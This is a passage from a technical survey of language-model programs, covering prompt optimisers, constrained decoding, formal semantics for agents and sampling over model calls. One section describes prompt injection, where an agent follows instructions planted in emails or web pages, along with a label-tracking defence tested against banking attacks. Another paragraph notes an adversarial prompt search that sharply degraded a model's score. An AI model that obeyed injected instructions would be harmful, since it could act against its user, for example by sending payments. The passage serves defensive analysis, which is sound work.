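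On Iris, a classic task of identifying flowers from their measurements, MIPRO scored 88.6% on the test data, compared with 94.1% for examples alone. MIPRO had scored 98.4% on the training data, which suggests that it overfitted.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts after reading the trace

GEPA, the optimiser of Agrawal and colleagues, uses a program's intermediate text to improve its prompts. It runs the program on a few training examples and selects one step to improve. It then gives a language model that step's current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error. The model generates a written diagnosis of what went wrong and a new prompt. If the program scores higher on the same examples with the new prompt, GEPA adds this version to a pool and tests it on a larger set.

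GEPA keeps each version that leads on at least one example, unless another version makes it redundant. It then picks which one to improve next, with a probability that grows with the number of examples that version leads on. It might therefore keep one help-desk prompt that does best on billing questions and another that does best on login problems, even if one has a lower average. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimiser always developed the current best version.

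In the HotPotQA program, the prompt for the second search began as a one-line instruction to write a query from a question and a summary. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, including to look for what the first search had missed and not to paraphrase the question. In one of its examples, the question is about the population of a region. If the first search found only a small parish, the second should look for the region.

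The table gives average scores over six tasks, from competition mathematics to fact-checking. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, and MIPROv2 is a later version of MIPRO.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B | – | 62.0 |

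GEPA shares several authors with DSPy and MIPRO, so they had no reason to neglect MIPRO as someone else's method. The paper's headline claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO is weaker. This figure comes from an instruction-following task on which GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's whole search took 3,593 runs, and counting all of them reduces the ratio to about seven. GRPO also scored slightly below the untrained model on that task, at 35.9% compared with 36.9%. On AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, GRPO beat GEPA by 38% to 32%.

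Agrawal and colleagues describe the reflection as implicit credit assignment, meaning that the model works out which steps caused a failure. But GEPA rewrites the steps in turn, and the only check on the written diagnosis is the new prompt's score. A mistaken diagnosis therefore goes uncorrected if it happens to produce a better prompt. By the calculation above, two thirds of the help desk's incorrect answers follow a wrong summary. GEPA would produce a plausible explanation of each failure, without estimating how likely that explanation is.

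### Deep Language Networks: fitting a hidden string

The probabilistic reading drives the algorithm itself in Sordoni, Yuan and colleagues (2023), *Joint Prompt Optimization of Stacked LLMs using Variational Inference*. They treat a call as a layer in a network, with its prompt as the parameter to learn, and call two or more stacked calls a Deep Language Network. In the two-layer version, the first call writes a hidden string $h$ and the second writes the answer $y$:

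$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x, \pi_0)\; p(y \mid h, x, \pi_1).$$

This is the familiar sum over thoughts, with a separate prompt for each call. Sordoni and colleagues describe their networks as instances of the cascades of Dohan and colleagues. Since nobody can compute the sum, they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm,

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_h q(h) \log\big[p(h \mid x, \pi_0)\, p(y \mid h, x, \pi_1)\big] + H(q),$$

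where $q$ is any distribution over hidden strings and $H(q)$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the posterior over hidden strings given the right answer.

In each round, the algorithm samples five hidden strings per training example, in part from a prompt that reveals the right answer. It weights each string by the product in the square brackets. Suppose summary A has probability 0.02 under the current prompts and summary B has probability 0.005, and the right answer has probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. The products are 0.002 and 0.004, so B gets twice the weight of A although it was only a quarter as likely. The algorithm then tries 20 new prompts for each call. It keeps the first-call prompt that makes the heavily weighted summaries most probable, and the second-call prompt that makes the right answer most probable given those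 summaries.

The posterior supplies a target for an unlabelled step. MIPRO has no such target, and GEPA has only a model's assessment of what the step should have produced. The approximation is crude because, with this weighting, the bound counts only the five sampled strings. The first prompt also hardly changed in early experiments, so Sordoni and colleagues added a bonus, which is not part of the bound, for avoiding hidden strings that had led to wrong answers.

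The experiments used GPT-3 and three runs per task. The second layer improved on a single optimised call by an average of 7.2 points across five tasks. Most of this gain came from two tasks with very uncertain results. The score on a navigation task rose from 68.5% to 83.1%, with a margin of error of 24.7 points, and the score on a date task rose from 55.7% to 75.2%, with a margin of 14.8. Plain chain-of-thought prompting, which also makes two calls but optimises nothing, reached 72.4% on the date task.

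The method also needs the model's probability for a user-supplied string. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues object that commercial services increasingly return only text, which rules the method out for many models. MIPRO and GEPA work with any model that returns text, but they do not compute a posterior over hidden strings.

### Constraints in LMQL and flows in PDL

Other declarative languages let developers write the prompts themselves and automate something else. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presents LMQL, in which a prompt is a text with named gaps and the developer states constraints on what may fill them. In one example, the model first names an expert on a question and then answers as that expert would. Without constraints, GPT-2 sometimes filled the first gap with a rambling sentence. The developer can limit that gap to at most three words.

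LMQL applies such constraints while the model is writing. Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text. It sets $m_t = 1$ for those and $m_t = 0$ for the rest, and draws from

$$p'(t) = \frac{m_t\, p(t)}{\sum_s m_s\, p(s)}.$$

A simpler system would generate the whole text, check it, and start again if the check failed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report cost savings of 26% to 85% on paid services.

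Drawing tokens in this way produces output that satisfies the constraint, but its distribution can be far from the posterior obtained by conditioning on the constraint. Suppose the model starts its reply with X 90% of the time and with Y 10% of the time. After X, only 1% of continuations satisfy the constraint, and after Y, 90% do. Both first tokens can lead to a permitted reply, so LMQL starts with X 90% of the time. Among the model's own replies that satisfy the constraint, however, only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or about 9%, start with X.

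LMQL can also return probabilities instead of a sampled value for the last gap. In a packing-list example, the model generates a list of two things to take on a trip, and the program then returns the model's probability of choosing each one as the most important. These probabilities are conditional on the list generated in that run and are not averaged over other lists the model might have generated.

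In IBM's PDL, developers write the whole flow as data in YAML, a plain-text format for nested lists and named fields, and an interpreter runs it. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) contrasts this with PromptML and Microsoft's POML, which organise the contents of a single prompt. *Representing Prompting Patterns with PDL* (2025) describes a type system that checks each model call's input and output. A developer can require, for example, that a call return the name of a tool and its arguments.

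By default, each PDL call receives all the text so far. In an example from *PPDL*, which extends the language with probabilities, the first call generates a plan in English and the second generates a Python function. The second call receives the problem and the plan without any code to pass them along. This is convenient, but it adds dependencies between steps. If the help desk ran this way, the drafting call would receive the customer's report as well as the summary, and the check would receive both along with the answer. The three-factor formula would then no longer hold, because it assumes that the check depends only on the answer. A DSPy signature lists the inputs of each step, so the dependencies are easier to read from the code.

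Because PDL flows are data, software can rewrite them. *AutoPDL* (Spiess, Vaziri and colleagues, 2025) searches over worked examples, instructions and prompting patterns, such as chain of thought or a loop of reasoning and tool calls. It begins with 100 candidates and 16 test questions, then repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates and doubles the number of questions. The result is another PDL program, which a developer can read and edit.

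The largest gain, 68.9 points, probably reflects formatting more than reasoning. An older IBM model's score rose from 6.5% to 75.4% on a set of true-or-false claims, where guessing would score far higher than 6.5%. The scoring rule counted a reply as wrong unless its last line contained exactly one of the words "true" and "false", so the model had most likely been answering in the wrong format at first.

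### What optimised programs explain

These frameworks make failures easier to locate than one long prompt that does everything, because engineers can inspect the intermediate outputs. If a help-desk answer is wrong, an engineer can open the trace and check whether the mistake was already in the summary.

But a step's name doesn't guarantee what the step does. The one-step GSM8K program had fields for a question and an answer but none for reasoning. When Khattab and colleagues inspected the optimised prompts, they found that the examples let the model reason inside the answer field. The metric used only the last number in the answer, so answers that included reasoning could still pass. Some of the rise from 25.2% to 61.7% therefore probably came from reasoning that the program didn't declare and that a graph drawn from its code would omit.

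An optimised prompt can be readable without explaining why it works. GEPA's advice about the second search makes sense, but the optimiser scores the prompt as a whole, so no one knows which sentences raised the score. Small changes in wording can change the score a lot. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accidentally misspelt a flower's name in their Iris prompt and kept the misspelt version as a second test. Optimising only the instructions raised the misspelt version's score from 32% to 56.7% and lowered the correctly spelt version's from 40.9% to 36.4%. Correcting the spelling can explain the rise, but not why the corrected prompt finished 20 points above the one that was spelt correctly from the start.

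Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find instructions that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt was normal except for added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, but it reduced GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The traces showed that the immediate cause was formatting, as most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Explaining why the trivia had this effect would require studying what happens inside the model call.

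Testing a prompt on other models gives indirect evidence about why it works. A prompt that describes the task well should help many models, while one that exploits a quirk of one model should not. The last row of the table above is evidence that GEPA's prompts describe the task well. The prompts it tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly, and they beat the prompts that MIPROv2 had tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini. However, half of the total gain came from HotPotQA, and on one of the two mathematics tasks the transferred prompts added only about one point, compared with six for direct tuning.

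Spiess and colleagues found similar transfer from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o-mini, which gained 13.1 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims. The baseline prompts contained no worked examples, so some of the gain may come from having any examples at all. The best prompt pattern also varied between models. On GSM8K, all three Llama models in the main experiment did best with chain of thought and worked examples, while three of the four IBM models did best with the plain question. A transferred prompt can therefore improve the new model's results without using the pattern that suits it best.

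## Giving exact meaning to conversations, tools and loops

The programs so far name every string and list the inputs of every call. That suits a chain like the help desk, where the drafting call takes only the summary as input. An agent usually sends the whole conversation with each call, as PDL does by default, so any earlier message can affect the next reply. The model may also write code that the system runs, and this code can make calls that aren't in the original program. The agent may never stop. A fixed list of variables can't describe such an agent, because nobody knows in advance which random draws a run will make.

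A formal semantics solves this problem with rules that specify how each instruction changes the state of a run, and with what probability. The rules apply to any program in the language, including one that a model writes during a run. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give such rules for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They wrote the rules to prove a security property, but the same rules also define a probability distribution for every agent written in the language.

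### Four instructions for a conversation

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. The expression $\lambda x.\,e$ is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns $e$, and running it means replacing $x$ in $e$ with the actual input. To this LLMbda adds a state, which is the list of messages in the current conversation, and four instructions:

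- `send e` computes the value of `e` and adds it to the conversation as a prompt.
- `recv` samples a reply from the model given the whole conversation, adds the reply to the conversation and runs it as code.
- `fork e` runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, keeps the resulting value and discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A call is a `send` followed by a `recv`. Every reply is run as code, and a number or a quoted sentence is a very short program whose value is itself. If the reply is a function, the rest of the program can apply it, and the function may contain further calls. The rules therefore need no special case for code that a model wrote. If the reply isn't valid code, the program receives an error message that it can handle.

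One of the paper's examples extracts postcodes from three addresses. The program gives the model detailed instructions once, then asks about each address inside its own `fork`. Each `fork` inherits the instructions but doesn't include the other addresses. A `fork` that begins with `clear` creates a sub-agent that starts with an empty conversation.

### The weight of a run

Let $M(r \mid c)$ be the probability that the model replies $r$ to the conversation $c$. Only `recv` is random. If it draws $r$ and the rest of the run has weight $w$, the whole run has weight $M(r \mid c) \cdot w$. Every other instruction has probability 1. A run with the trace $s = r_1, \dots, r_n$ therefore has the weight

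$$w(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} M(r_i \mid c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the conversation just before the $i$-th reply. This is the product from the earlier cascades, except that the number of factors can differ from run to run and each factor can depend on everything in the conversation.

A program's *denotation* is the distribution it defines over final states, each of which consists of a conversation $c'$ and a value $v$:

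$$[\![c, e]\!](c', v) = \sum_{s} w(s).$$

The sum runs over all traces that take the program $e$ from the conversation $c$ to that final state. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a program that asks a model twice to flip a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads and returns the number of heads. Heads then tails has weight 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and so does tails then heads. Both return 1, but they count as separate outcomes because the final conversations differ. If each flip takes place inside a `fork`, both runs end with the same empty conversation and their weights add up to 0.42.

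### A retry loop that may never end

A common loop asks a model for code and, if the reply isn't valid, sends back an error message and asks again. In simplified notation:

```
retry(prompt):
    send prompt
    r = recv
    if r is valid: return r
    otherwise: retry("Error. Try again.")
```

Suppose the first reply is valid with probability 0.6, and each failed attempt halves the chance that the next reply is valid, because failed attempts stay in the conversation and the model tends to repeat its mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the same rules apply to any others.

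| Trace | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| valid | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| invalid, valid | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.720 |
| invalid, invalid, valid | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.042 | 0.762 |
| three invalid, then valid | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.075 ≈ 0.018 | 0.780 |

The total approaches about 0.796, and the remaining 0.204 is the probability that the loop runs forever. A distribution whose total may be less than 1 is called a *subdistribution*, and Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program has one. Someone watching this loop can see only which runs have finished so far, but we can calculate that about 93% of the runs still going after four attempts will never finish.

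Either of two small changes removes the gap. If each attempt runs inside a `fork` with the original prompt, the model's input leaves out earlier failures, so the chance of success stays at 0.6 and the weights 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.096 + … add up to 1. The drawback is that the input also leaves out the error messages. Alternatively, the program can give up after five attempts and return "max retries", as the paper's version does. This makes failure a visible outcome with a probability of about 0.21, which brings the total to 1.

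Garby and colleagues interpret the missing probability mass as the probability of non-termination. Crashes also contribute to it, since a run that stops with a runtime error has no final value. Unlike `observe` in the two-coin program, the rules do not rescale the remaining probabilities. LLMbda has no instruction for conditioning on evidence, while PPDL provides one for flows of model calls.

### Noninterference

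LLMbda addresses prompt injection, in which an agent reads an email or web page that contains instructions and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Attackers can look for wording that passes a scan for suspicious content, so LLMbda instead tracks where data came from.

Every value carries a label, which in the basic version marks it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value computed from several others combines their labels. The conversation has a label too, so once the help desk sends an untrusted customer report to a model, every later reply in that conversation counts as untrusted. If the model's reply is code, the results of that code inherit the label. A `fork` that begins with `clear` keeps the report from making the main conversation untrusted, because the report enters only the temporary one. The summary that comes back still counts as untrusted, and a tool that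 sends money can refuse to act on it.

The theorem compares two runs from the position of an observer at a level $m$, who sees only values with certain labels. Write $c_0 \sim_m c_1$ and $e_0 \sim_m e_1$ if two conversations and two programs differ only in parts that the observer cannot see. *Noninterference* means that the observer cannot tell such runs apart by their results. For random programs that may not stop, Garby and colleagues state it as

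$$c_0 \sim_m c_1 \ \text{ and } \ e_0 \sim_m e_1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad [\![c_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![c_1, e_1]\!]_m,$$

where the subscript $m$ groups together outcomes that look the same to the observer. The symbol $\smile$ means that the two subdistributions are compatible: some third subdistribution gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. If both programs always finish, both totals are 1 and compatibility means that the distributions are equal. Hidden data may therefore affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees.

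Garby and colleagues tried a simpler definition, which compares the distributions among runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. For example, a program could flip a fair coin and publish the result, unless a secret is "yes" and the coin lands heads, in which case it loops forever. The program publishes heads and tails with probability 1/2 each when the secret is "no", but heads with probability 0 and tails with probability 1/2 when the secret is "yes". Among finished runs, heads drops from 50% to 0%, although the secret affected only whether the program finished. The two subdistributions are still compatible, because the first is at least as large as the second for both outcomes.

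The paper limits how much termination can reveal by proving that the statistical distance between two compatible subdistributions is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the example, these probabilities are 0 and 1/2, so the bound is 1/4, which equals the actual distance.

The proof uses an altered version of the program that skips any computation that depends on something the observer cannot see and substitutes a dummy value. This version finishes at least as often as the original, and it behaves identically for both inputs because it never uses the parts that differ. It therefore supplies the third subdistribution that compatibility requires.

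The argument holds whatever the model replies. The function $M$ can be any assignment of probabilities to strings, even one chosen by an attacker, so the theorem applies to both current and future models. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee that the answers are good. An agent that misreads its user's instructions and pays the wrong person still satisfies the theorem, provided that no untrusted data influenced the payment.

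### The proof in Lean and the banking test

Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a formal proof, to write the rules, the theorems and the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs. One of the checked theorems treats the model as a table of answers, with an entry for each combination of request number and possible conversation. If every entry is drawn independently from $M$, the interpreter using that table reaches each final state with the probability given by the program's denotation.

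The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and applying it to real systems assumes that replies follow $M$. A service that returned stored replies to repeated requests would violate the independence assumption. The assumption also fails for a service that keeps hidden reasoning between requests, as in ARC Prize's second harness, unless the conversation includes that reasoning.

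Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to test whether an agent can be useful under these restrictions. Randori writes the code for a task before it reads any untrusted data, practises on made-up account data, and then runs a final version on the real account. They tested it on the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark, which pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 injected attacks. Across three models and three repetitions, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

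The two failures involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent could pay because LLMbda has an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that using `endorse` weakens the protection against untrusted input but cannot expose secrets. Without `endorse`, the agent resisted this attack too but could not complete legitimate tasks of the same kind.

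The table gives the results for the two models that Garby and colleagues also ran with CaMeL, an earlier defence with a similar design. The CaMeL counts leave out runs that did not complete.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
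| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The attack results are weaker evidence for label tracking than they look, because CaMeL resisted about 99% of attacks even with its checks switched off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the code for the user's task would never use the tool the attacker needs, so writing the code first is enough to defeat the attack. Only the other 47 combinations test the labels. Randori completes many more tasks than CaMeL with checks on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which makes its tasks easier to complete.

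The theorem therefore supports label tracking more strongly than the benchmark does. The theorem's guarantee covers a bank account only if the developer labels every source correctly and puts checks on every sensitive tool.

### Types and bounded loops in $\lambda_A$

LLMbda has no types and allows loops without a limit. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) instead restricts programs so that developers can check some properties before running them. In $\lambda_A$, a model call has the type $\text{Str} \to \text{Str}$, so it takes a string and returns a string. Tools, branches, pairs and memory also have types. If a developer connects a step that returns a pair of strings to a model call that expects one string, they get an error before the first run.

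Liu proves that a program with consistent types either returns a value of the declared type or fails at an explicit check, called a guard. This guarantee is modest because almost every value in an agent is a string. A correct summary and a garbled one have the same type, so only a guard written to detect garbled summaries could distinguish them.

The theorems cover only temperature 0, where Liu treats each call as an ordinary function with one reply per input. The help desk's 0.8 could then describe only the share of reports that the first call summarises correctly, not repeated summaries of one report. Liu argues that this covers most practical use, since 72% of the surveyed configurations that state a temperature set it at 0.3 or lower, but replies can still vary at 0.3. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.3 leaves the less likely one with a 1% chance,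 and a reply with 50 such choices would use the likelier token every time in only about 61% of runs. The first configuration in Liu's paper sets a higher temperature, 0.7.

Loops in $\lambda_A$ carry a counter. The loop $\text{fix}_n\, e$ gives its body $e$ a reference to the same loop with the counter reduced by one:

$$\text{fix}_0\, e\, v \to v, \qquad \text{fix}_n\, e\, v \to e\,(\lambda x.\ \text{fix}_{n-1}\, e\, x)\, v.$$

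When the counter reaches 0, the loop returns its current input unchanged. The loop always stops if the calls and tools in it stop, so the probabilities of its possible results sum to 1. But an agent that runs out of steps returns its unfinished state like a normal result, whereas the retry loop returned "max retries".

### Counting steps and costs

Liu's termination theorem also gives a number: for any body $e$, the loop takes at most $n$ unfoldings, meaning uses of the second rule above. The proof assumes that the body calls the loop at most once per unfolding. Nothing in the paper's type system requires this, because the only condition on $e$ is that it turns a function from $\tau$ to $\tau$ into another function of that type. The following body meets the condition and calls the loop twice:

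$$e = \lambda s.\, \lambda x.\ s\,(s\, x).$$

If $U(n)$ is the number of unfoldings, then $U(0) = 0$ and $U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1)$, which gives $U(n) = 2^n - 1$. With $n = 3$ the loop takes 7 unfoldings instead of 3, and with $n = 20$ it takes 1,048,575. The loop still stops and never nests more than $n$ levels deep, but the stated bound does not hold for it.

Liu reports that Coq, a proof checker like Lean, verified the termination result. If the Coq definitions match the paper's, the verified statement must either concern something weaker than the total number of unfoldings or include an extra condition.

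The theorem does hold for the agents that Liu mainly has in mind, which alternate between a model call and a tool and continue at most once per step. It fails for systems that divide their work. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, analyse such a system, which splits a long document into parts, processes each part in the same way and combines the results. Their loop stops because the parts keep shrinking until they fit into one call. For a document of $n$ tokens, $k$ parts per split and a maximum part size of $\tau$, they give the number of model calls as

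$$k^d + 1, \qquad d = \lceil \log_k (n/\tau) \rceil.$$

The extra call identifies the type of task. A document of 128,000 tokens, split in half repeatedly until each part has 8,000, has $d = 4$ and needs 17 calls. The recursion unfolds $2^5 - 1 = 31$ times over five levels, once for each of the 16 parts at the bottom and the 15 splits above them. Liu's bound would allow 5 unfoldings.

Roy and colleagues call their count exact, but it holds only if the program skips no parts and combines results with ordinary code. Their plan for summaries uses the model to combine them, which would add at most 15 calls to the count. The total is still known before the run starts. The system they compare theirs with lets the model write its own control code in an open-ended loop, so no such count exists for it.

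Liu's cost bound has a separate problem. It limits the cost of a run to $n$ times the cost of the most expensive single call to a model or tool, on the grounds that each unfolding makes at most one such call. But one step of the agent in the paper first calls the model and then runs a tool. For a loop that continues at most once per step, the bound should be

$$\text{cost} \le n\,(c_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{tool}}).$$

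With 20 steps, \$0.01 per model call and \$0.005 per tool call, an agent can spend \$0.30, while Liu's formula gives \$0.20. The paper's validation allows two calls per step for most of its agents. Its text gives a maximum of \$0.20 in one place and \$0.40 in another for what appears to be the same kind of agent. The measurements don't show which maximum is correct, because none of the five tested programs made more than $n$ calls.

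The price of a call also rises during a run, because each prompt contains the results of earlier steps. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000, then 20 model calls use 210,000 prompt tokens, compared with 20,000 if every prompt stayed as short as the first. A developer therefore needs to limit prompt length as well as the number of steps.

### Rearranging a pipeline

Liu writes $a \gg b$ for a pipeline that runs $a$ and passes its output to $b$, and proves two laws:

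$$(a \gg b) \gg c = a \gg (b \gg c), \qquad a \gg \text{id} = \text{id} \gg a = a,$$

where $\text{id}$ returns its input unchanged. The first means that grouping doesn't matter. A developer can package the help desk's summarising and drafting steps as one component, or the drafting and checking steps, and the results stay the same. The second allows software to delete steps that do nothing.

At temperature 0 these are the usual laws for composing functions. Liu leaves random calls to future work, but the laws carry over if the pipeline sums over the intermediate string $h$:

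$$(a \gg b)(y \mid x) = \sum_h a(h \mid x)\, b(y \mid h).$$

This is the same kind of sum as the one over thoughts, and summing over the intermediate strings in a different order does not change the total.

The laws don't justify every rearrangement that looks harmless. Neither law justifies replacing two model calls with one, so they don't establish Liu's suggestion that a chain of two agents might be equivalent to a single agent with a combined prompt. Grouping can also change behaviour if the developer implements a group as a sub-agent with its own conversation. This adds a `fork` in LLMbda, so the next step no longer receives the messages that the group exchanged.

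### Checking 835 configurations

Many developers define agents in configuration files, often YAML. Liu translated 835 such files from GitHub into $\lambda_A$ and checked them with a linter, a tool that looks for mistakes without running the program. The linter found at least one error in 786 files, or 94.1%. Liu calls these files structurally incomplete. The most common error, in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. Another 282 files had no system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

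Most of these agents are probably not broken. More than half of the files came from CrewAI, a framework that ends the loop itself and has developers define tools in Python code. When Liu revised the rule to recognise other ways of stopping, only 88 of the 483 cases remained errors. Of the others, 95 had a step limit and 300 relied on their framework to stop.

Liu inspected the repositories behind 50 errors from frameworks other than CrewAI to check whether the reported item was really missing. In 27 cases it was missing from both the configuration and the code, a precision of 54%. In the other 23, the code or its environment supplied it. An extended linter that also read the Python code removed 22 of those 23 false alarms, raising precision to 96%. On a larger sample of 175 errors, reading the code raised precision from 51% to 100%, although for CrewAI Liu relied on general knowledge of the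 framework instead of inspecting each file.

Even a correct error message shows only that an item is missing, not that the agent fails. For example, Liu justifies the rule about system prompts by claiming that an empty prompt makes the model's output as random as possible, but a model without a system prompt can still answer the user's message normally. The study is more informative about where agent programs are written. For nearly half of the inspected errors, the configuration file contained only part of the program, so anyone who wants to calculate with such a system must first recover the rest from its code.

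## Conditioning a program on checks of its own output

Suppose the help desk's third call has returned "ok" for a draft. The draft is now more likely to be correct than one picked at random, and the company might decide to send customers only drafts that pass. The revised probability and the filter come from the same operation: multiply the probability of every run by a score, then divide by the total. For a trace $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$ and score $w(\tau)$, the posterior is

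$$p(\tau \mid \text{scores}) = \frac{p(\tau)\, w(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\, w(\tau').$$

A yes-or-no check gives a score of 1 to runs that pass and 0 to the rest, so $Z$ is the probability of passing. For the help desk,

$$Z = 0.76 \times 0.9 + 0.24 \times 0.3 = 0.684 + 0.072 = 0.756,$$

and 0.684 / 0.756, or 90.5%, of the drafts that pass are correct, compared with 76% of all drafts.

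This takes a few lines of arithmetic because the help desk has only eight traces. Exact methods also exist for larger programs whose calls have few possible outcomes, but systems with real calls have to estimate the posterior from samples.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method runs the whole program, returns the result if it passes, and starts again if it doesn't. The average number of tries is $1/Z$, or 1.32 for the help desk. That comes to about four model calls per delivered answer, compared with two if the desk sent every draft unchecked.

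Rejection sampling needs only text from the model, and every result it returns is an exact draw from the posterior. It takes many runs when few of them pass every check. If a program has ten checks and a run has a 50% chance of passing each one, it takes 1,024 runs on average to get one that passes all ten. A run that fails the tenth check also wastes the nine steps that passed.

### Importance sampling

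Importance sampling keeps every run and counts it in proportion to its score. After $N$ runs with results $v_1, \dots, v_N$ and scores $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the estimated probability of a result $v$ is

$$\hat p(v) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[v_i = v]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The same formula can correct for drawing runs from the wrong distribution. If the runs come from a distribution $q$ instead of $p$, each score needs an extra factor of $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, use this factor to correct the distortion that LMQL's token masking causes. In the earlier example, masked replies started with X 90% of the time, although only 9% of the permitted replies do. At each token, the correction multiplies the reply's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.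 Replies that start with X then have an average weight of 0.01, and those that start with Y have an average weight of 0.9. The weighted share of X is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), which is the correct 9%.

Importance sampling fails when a few runs carry nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. Ten runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one run has weight 1 and the other nine have weight 0.01 each, the effective sample size is about 1.2, and those nine runs contribute little to the estimate. Long programs with many checks tend to produce such uneven weights, because a run's weight is the product of its scores.

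### Particle filtering

Particle filtering, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, applies the scores before the runs finish. It starts $N$ copies of the program, called particles, and pauses them at each check. It then draws $N$ new particles from the old ones. *Parallelizable Feynman-Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2026) specifies that the expected number of copies of a particle is $N$ times its share of the total weight. The new particles continue independently with equal weights.

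Suppose the help desk adds a judge that scores right summaries 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. Of 100 particles, about 80 have a right summary and 20 a wrong one, so the two groups have total weights of 72 and 6. After resampling, the split is about 92 to 8. Importance sampling would give the same final proportions, but it would generate drafts from all 20 wrong summaries.

Checking after every step saves more computation as the number of steps grows. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the model gets each one right only 10% of the time. One run in a thousand gets all three right, so 100 independent runs have about a 10% chance of including a correct one. With a reliable check after every step, about ten of 100 particles survive the first check, resampling copies them back up to 100, and the process repeats. This almost always finds a solution.

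Unreliable early scores can permanently remove good particles, since deleted particles are never restored. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this failure in mathematical reasoning, where overconfident scoring models eliminated promising partial solutions and the search converged on poor ones. The paper's method keeps the particles more varied and looks ahead before resampling.

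Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove how the error depends on the model and the scores. For a program with $H$ steps, the distance between the particle filter's output distribution and the posterior is at most

$$H \sqrt{\frac{C\,(1 + D)}{N}},$$

where the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. $C$ bounds how many times more probable a next step is under the posterior than under the model itself. $D$ measures how far the scores of partial runs are from ideal ones, which would equal each partial run's expected final score. With $H = 10$, $C = 2$ and ideal scores, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 only from 20,000 particles. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Golowich and colleagues also prove that the standard algorithm needs a number that grows at least with $\sqrt{H}$, even when the scores are ideal. A variant that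 accepts or rejects each new step separately avoids this.

In tests on short stories from a small model, using 32 particles, the sampling error rose with both the mismatch between model and posterior and the inaccuracy of the scores. This correlation is a separate finding and not a consequence of the theorem, because at 32 particles the bound exceeds 1 for any program with six or more steps and so rules nothing out.

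The results were different on mathematics. Particle filtering did at least as well as picking the best of 32 independent solutions on most problems in the Math500 benchmark. But on the ten problems where Golowich and colleagues varied the scores, less accurate scores often led to more correct answers. They suspect that filtering with exaggerated scores removes wrong partial solutions more effectively. A developer who only wants correct answers may therefore do better with a distorted posterior than an accurate one.

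### The factor instruction in PPDL

These algorithms usually sit inside the application code, so changing the algorithm means rewriting the application. *PPDL* separates them. It adds a single instruction, `factor`, to the prompt language PDL. In simplified notation, its main example is:

```
plan = call("plan", problem)
factor(log-probability that a judge approves the plan)
solution = call("code", problem, plan)
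factor(penalty for errors and warnings in solution)
return solution
```

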